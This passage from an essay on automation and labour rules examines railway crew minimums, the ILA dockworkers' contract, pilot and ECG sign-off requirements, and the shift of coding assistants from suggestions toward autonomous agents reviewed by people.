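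Its accident figures are less convincing. The rate of accidents caused by human factors rose by more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022, but most trains had two people aboard throughout that period. In 2019 the FRA itself said that accident data did not show one-person crews to be less safe. National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person crews have operated safely and that no substantial data justify the rule. The court's majority replied that statistical certainty would require waiting for enough trains to crash.

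The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. That is a little under $1 million a year at the discount rate used for the estimate, or the cost of about nine conductors at $100,000 each. The railways said their largest cost was the wages they could have saved with smaller crews. The court called this cost speculative because a railway can apply to use a one-person crew.

The rule cannot cost only $6.6 million and also protect many jobs. If the FRA readily allows one-person crews, railways lose little money but conductors get little protection. If it usually refuses, many conductors keep their jobs, but the cost is far higher. The rule has probably saved few jobs so far, because most railways already used two-person crews.

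### The dockworkers' contract

Workers can also limit machines through collective bargaining. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), a dockworkers' union, and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents employers, have a contract that runs from October 2024 to September 2030. It covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

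USMX and ILA's *Master Contract* bans fully automated terminals and cargo-handling equipment, but defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". On a literal reading, an employer could comply by keeping one person to press a button. Other clauses are stricter. No port may use remotely operated cranes to load or unload ships. The contract also bars AI and other automation from clerical functions, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*.

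Under the contract, operators may remotely control new cranes that stack containers on land, but there must be at least one operator per crane whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. A terminal with 20 such cranes therefore needs 20 operators during those hours, even if software could let one person supervise five. When the terminal is serving only ships, local negotiators set the number. An employer could try to reduce staffing by serving trucks and ships at different times, but the national union would have to approve the lower number.

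Employers must also agree on staffing with the union before they buy new technology. If local talks fail after 120 days, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute before it goes to binding arbitration. The union can delay a machine for months but cannot veto it. An employer that breaks the technology rules must pay $10,000 a day, about what 23 experienced dockworkers earn in eight hours at the October 2026 rate of $54 an hour. The union may also stop work if an employer refuses to acknowledge a violation.

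An older part of the contract allows automation and compensates workers for it. Containers eliminated much of the work of loading loose cargo by hand. Since 1960 employers have paid a royalty on containers that ILA members did not pack or unpack, and they added more royalties in the 1970s. Two of these royalties, each $1 per ton, go towards extra pay for eligible dockworkers, so a container holding 20 tons of cargo brings them $40, less expenses. The payments share the gain from automation with existing workers but create no openings for new ones.

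All these protections expire in 2030 unless both sides renew them. The pilots' experience with the 737 suggests that they could be hard to keep. Arbitrators granted the third seat for one contract at a time, and the union had to defend it again as more airlines showed that they could manage without it.

### Coding tools without a rule

No law required programming tools to stay advisory, and they moved from advice to action in about four years. In June 2021 GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an assistant that suggested the next few lines of a program for the programmer to accept or ignore. In February 2025 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, which could search a project, edit its files and run tests. In May 2025 GitHub introduced an agent that works on an assigned task in the background and submits its changes for a person to review.

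That review keeps a human in the loop, but later in the process. With early Copilot, a programmer approved each suggestion, while an agent may make dozens of changes before anyone checks the result. As in the chains that Demirer and colleagues modelled, one check at the end replaces a check at every step. Claude Code normally asks permission before it changes a file or runs a command, but users can turn off many of these requests. They have good reason to, since an agent that keeps stopping for permission saves little time.

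Users of Anthropic's AI were already delegating many tasks to it in 2025, according to the company's own data. In an April 2025 analysis of 500,000 coding interactions, Anthropic classified 79 percent of Claude Code conversations as automation, compared with 49 percent of coding conversations in its ordinary chatbot. In the Anthropic Economic Index, which covers all kinds of work, the share of conversations in which the user handed over a whole task with little further discussion rose from 27 percent around the start of 2025 to 39 percent that August.

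Automation slightly exceeded collaboration among Claude's chatbot users in August 2025, but by November collaboration led again, by 52 percent to 45. Among businesses that connected Claude to their own software, 77 percent of use was classified as automation. People using a chatbot often want to discuss a problem, whereas a company has usually decided what it wants done before it builds the connection.

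### Why tools come under pressure to act

Gwern argues that tool AIs will lose to agents wherever the two compete, partly because a person slows the work down. If a machine takes ten minutes to prepare a case and a person takes ten minutes to approve it, making the machine ten times faster cuts the total from 20 minutes to 11. Removing the person as well cuts it to one. As the machine gets faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, so an employer gains more by removing them.

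In chess, for example, grandmasters playing with computer help in the 1990s chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves their programs suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But unlike medicine or transport, chess doesn't put anyone's safety at risk, so nobody had a legal reason to keep a person involved.

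Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. An agent can always refrain from acting, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, a campaign against superintelligent AI, companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

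Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". The history of regulated work suggests that legal limits can survive such pressure for a very long time. American rules required a copilot on larger airliners as early as 1931. According to *Single-pilot airline operations*, British law still requires two pilots on public-transport aircraft heavier than 5,700 kilograms, though that minimum may change. Doctors still sign ECG readings half a century after computers began making them.

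Such limits last when the penalty for breaking them exceeds the savings on labour. A hospital that lets software read a scan alone can lose Medicare's fee and its insurance cover, and a doctor who signs without looking can lose a licence. Programming had no such penalties. A company that let an agent change its software risked its own product, and it could test the changes before release. But ECGs show the limit of this reply to Gwern, because the law still requires a doctor's signature while the reading behind it has become faster.

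The second pilot has also outlasted the third crew member, the flight engineer, by decades. The flight engineer mainly did tasks that machines could take over, while a copilot can land the aircraft if the captain collapses. Better warning systems reduce the need for a flight engineer but don't replace that backup. ALPA also argued for a third crew member in case a pilot was incapacitated, but the copilot already met most of that need. The FRA's case for a conductor also rests partly on the risk of incapacity, which may help the train rule last. That case would weaken if a computer or a person on the ground could take over reliably.

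### Who is protected, and who pays

| Type of rule | Whom it protects | How long it has lasted | Who pays | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off rule, as for ECGs | People licensed to sign | Decades | Patients and insurers | Faster reviews, batch approval |
| Fixed crew, as under the 80,000-pound rule | Whoever gets the required seat | 17 years for new designs, longer on old aircraft | Airlines and passengers | Larger aircraft |
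| Minimum crew with exceptions, as on trains | Mainly conductors | Since 2024 | Railways and their customers | Longer trains, remote control, one-person permits |
| Labour contract, as at the docks | Workers the contract covers | Until 2030, unless renewed | Shipping lines and their customers | Ports outside the contract |

Batch approval defeats a sign-off rule because one person can approve any number of cases. Staffing floors have a similar weakness when they set the number of people per machine, since an employer can use bigger machines. Some American freight trains are now nearly three miles long. Under the two-person rule, moving 300 wagons takes six people if they are split into three trains, but only four if they are split into two. A floor tied to the amount of work, such as the daily limit on cervical smears, is harder to avoid this way.

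Work is easiest to move abroad when its product is information. If a rule requires only that a person approve a document, that person can be anywhere, though requiring a local licence makes this harder. Trains and cranes have to be staffed where the cargo is, so minimum staffing rules for them are harder to avoid by moving the jobs abroad. A shipping line could still avoid the rules at US ports for some containers by landing them in Canada and sending them south by rail.

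Neither type of rule does much when customers do the task themselves. A law requiring every tax office to employ two preparers per desk would not affect taxpayers who use software at home. It might even lead more people to use the software, because the offices would have to charge more. Only a restriction on the advice itself, like the bans on AI therapy, applies to the software.

A staffing floor is easiest to sustain when many customers share its cost. Suppose a train's second crew member, a conductor, costs $60 an hour and a trip takes ten hours. The conductor adds $6 per wagon on a train of 100 wagons, but $60 per wagon on a small railway's train of ten, which may be why the smaller railways got easier terms. Similarly, a flight engineer at $150 an hour on a two-hour flight with 120 passengers would add $2.50 to each ticket.

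But even a low-cost crew minimum cannot protect workers from a competitor that has no minimum. The railways told the FRA that automation could give lorries a labour-cost advantage. If a driverless lorry saves ten hours of a driver's time at $40 an hour, it saves $400 per load. Cutting the conductor would save the railway only $6 per wagon on a long train, which would do little to close the gap. If freight moved to driverless lorries, both train crew members' jobs would be at risk, whether or not the law required the second person.

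Sign-off rules also leave employers more room to cut labor than staffing floors do. New York's hospital executives need a rule change before they can remove radiologists from normal mammograms, but they can make radiologists read faster without permission. A staffing floor would block both savings. It would also keep people in jobs after the work had gone, and in Ide and Talamàs's model even the milder restriction to advice reduces total output. A floor therefore protects employment better but is harder to defend on any other ground. The flight engineer's seat was vulnerable for this reason, because regulators had required it for safety and could drop the requirement once they believed two people were safe enough.
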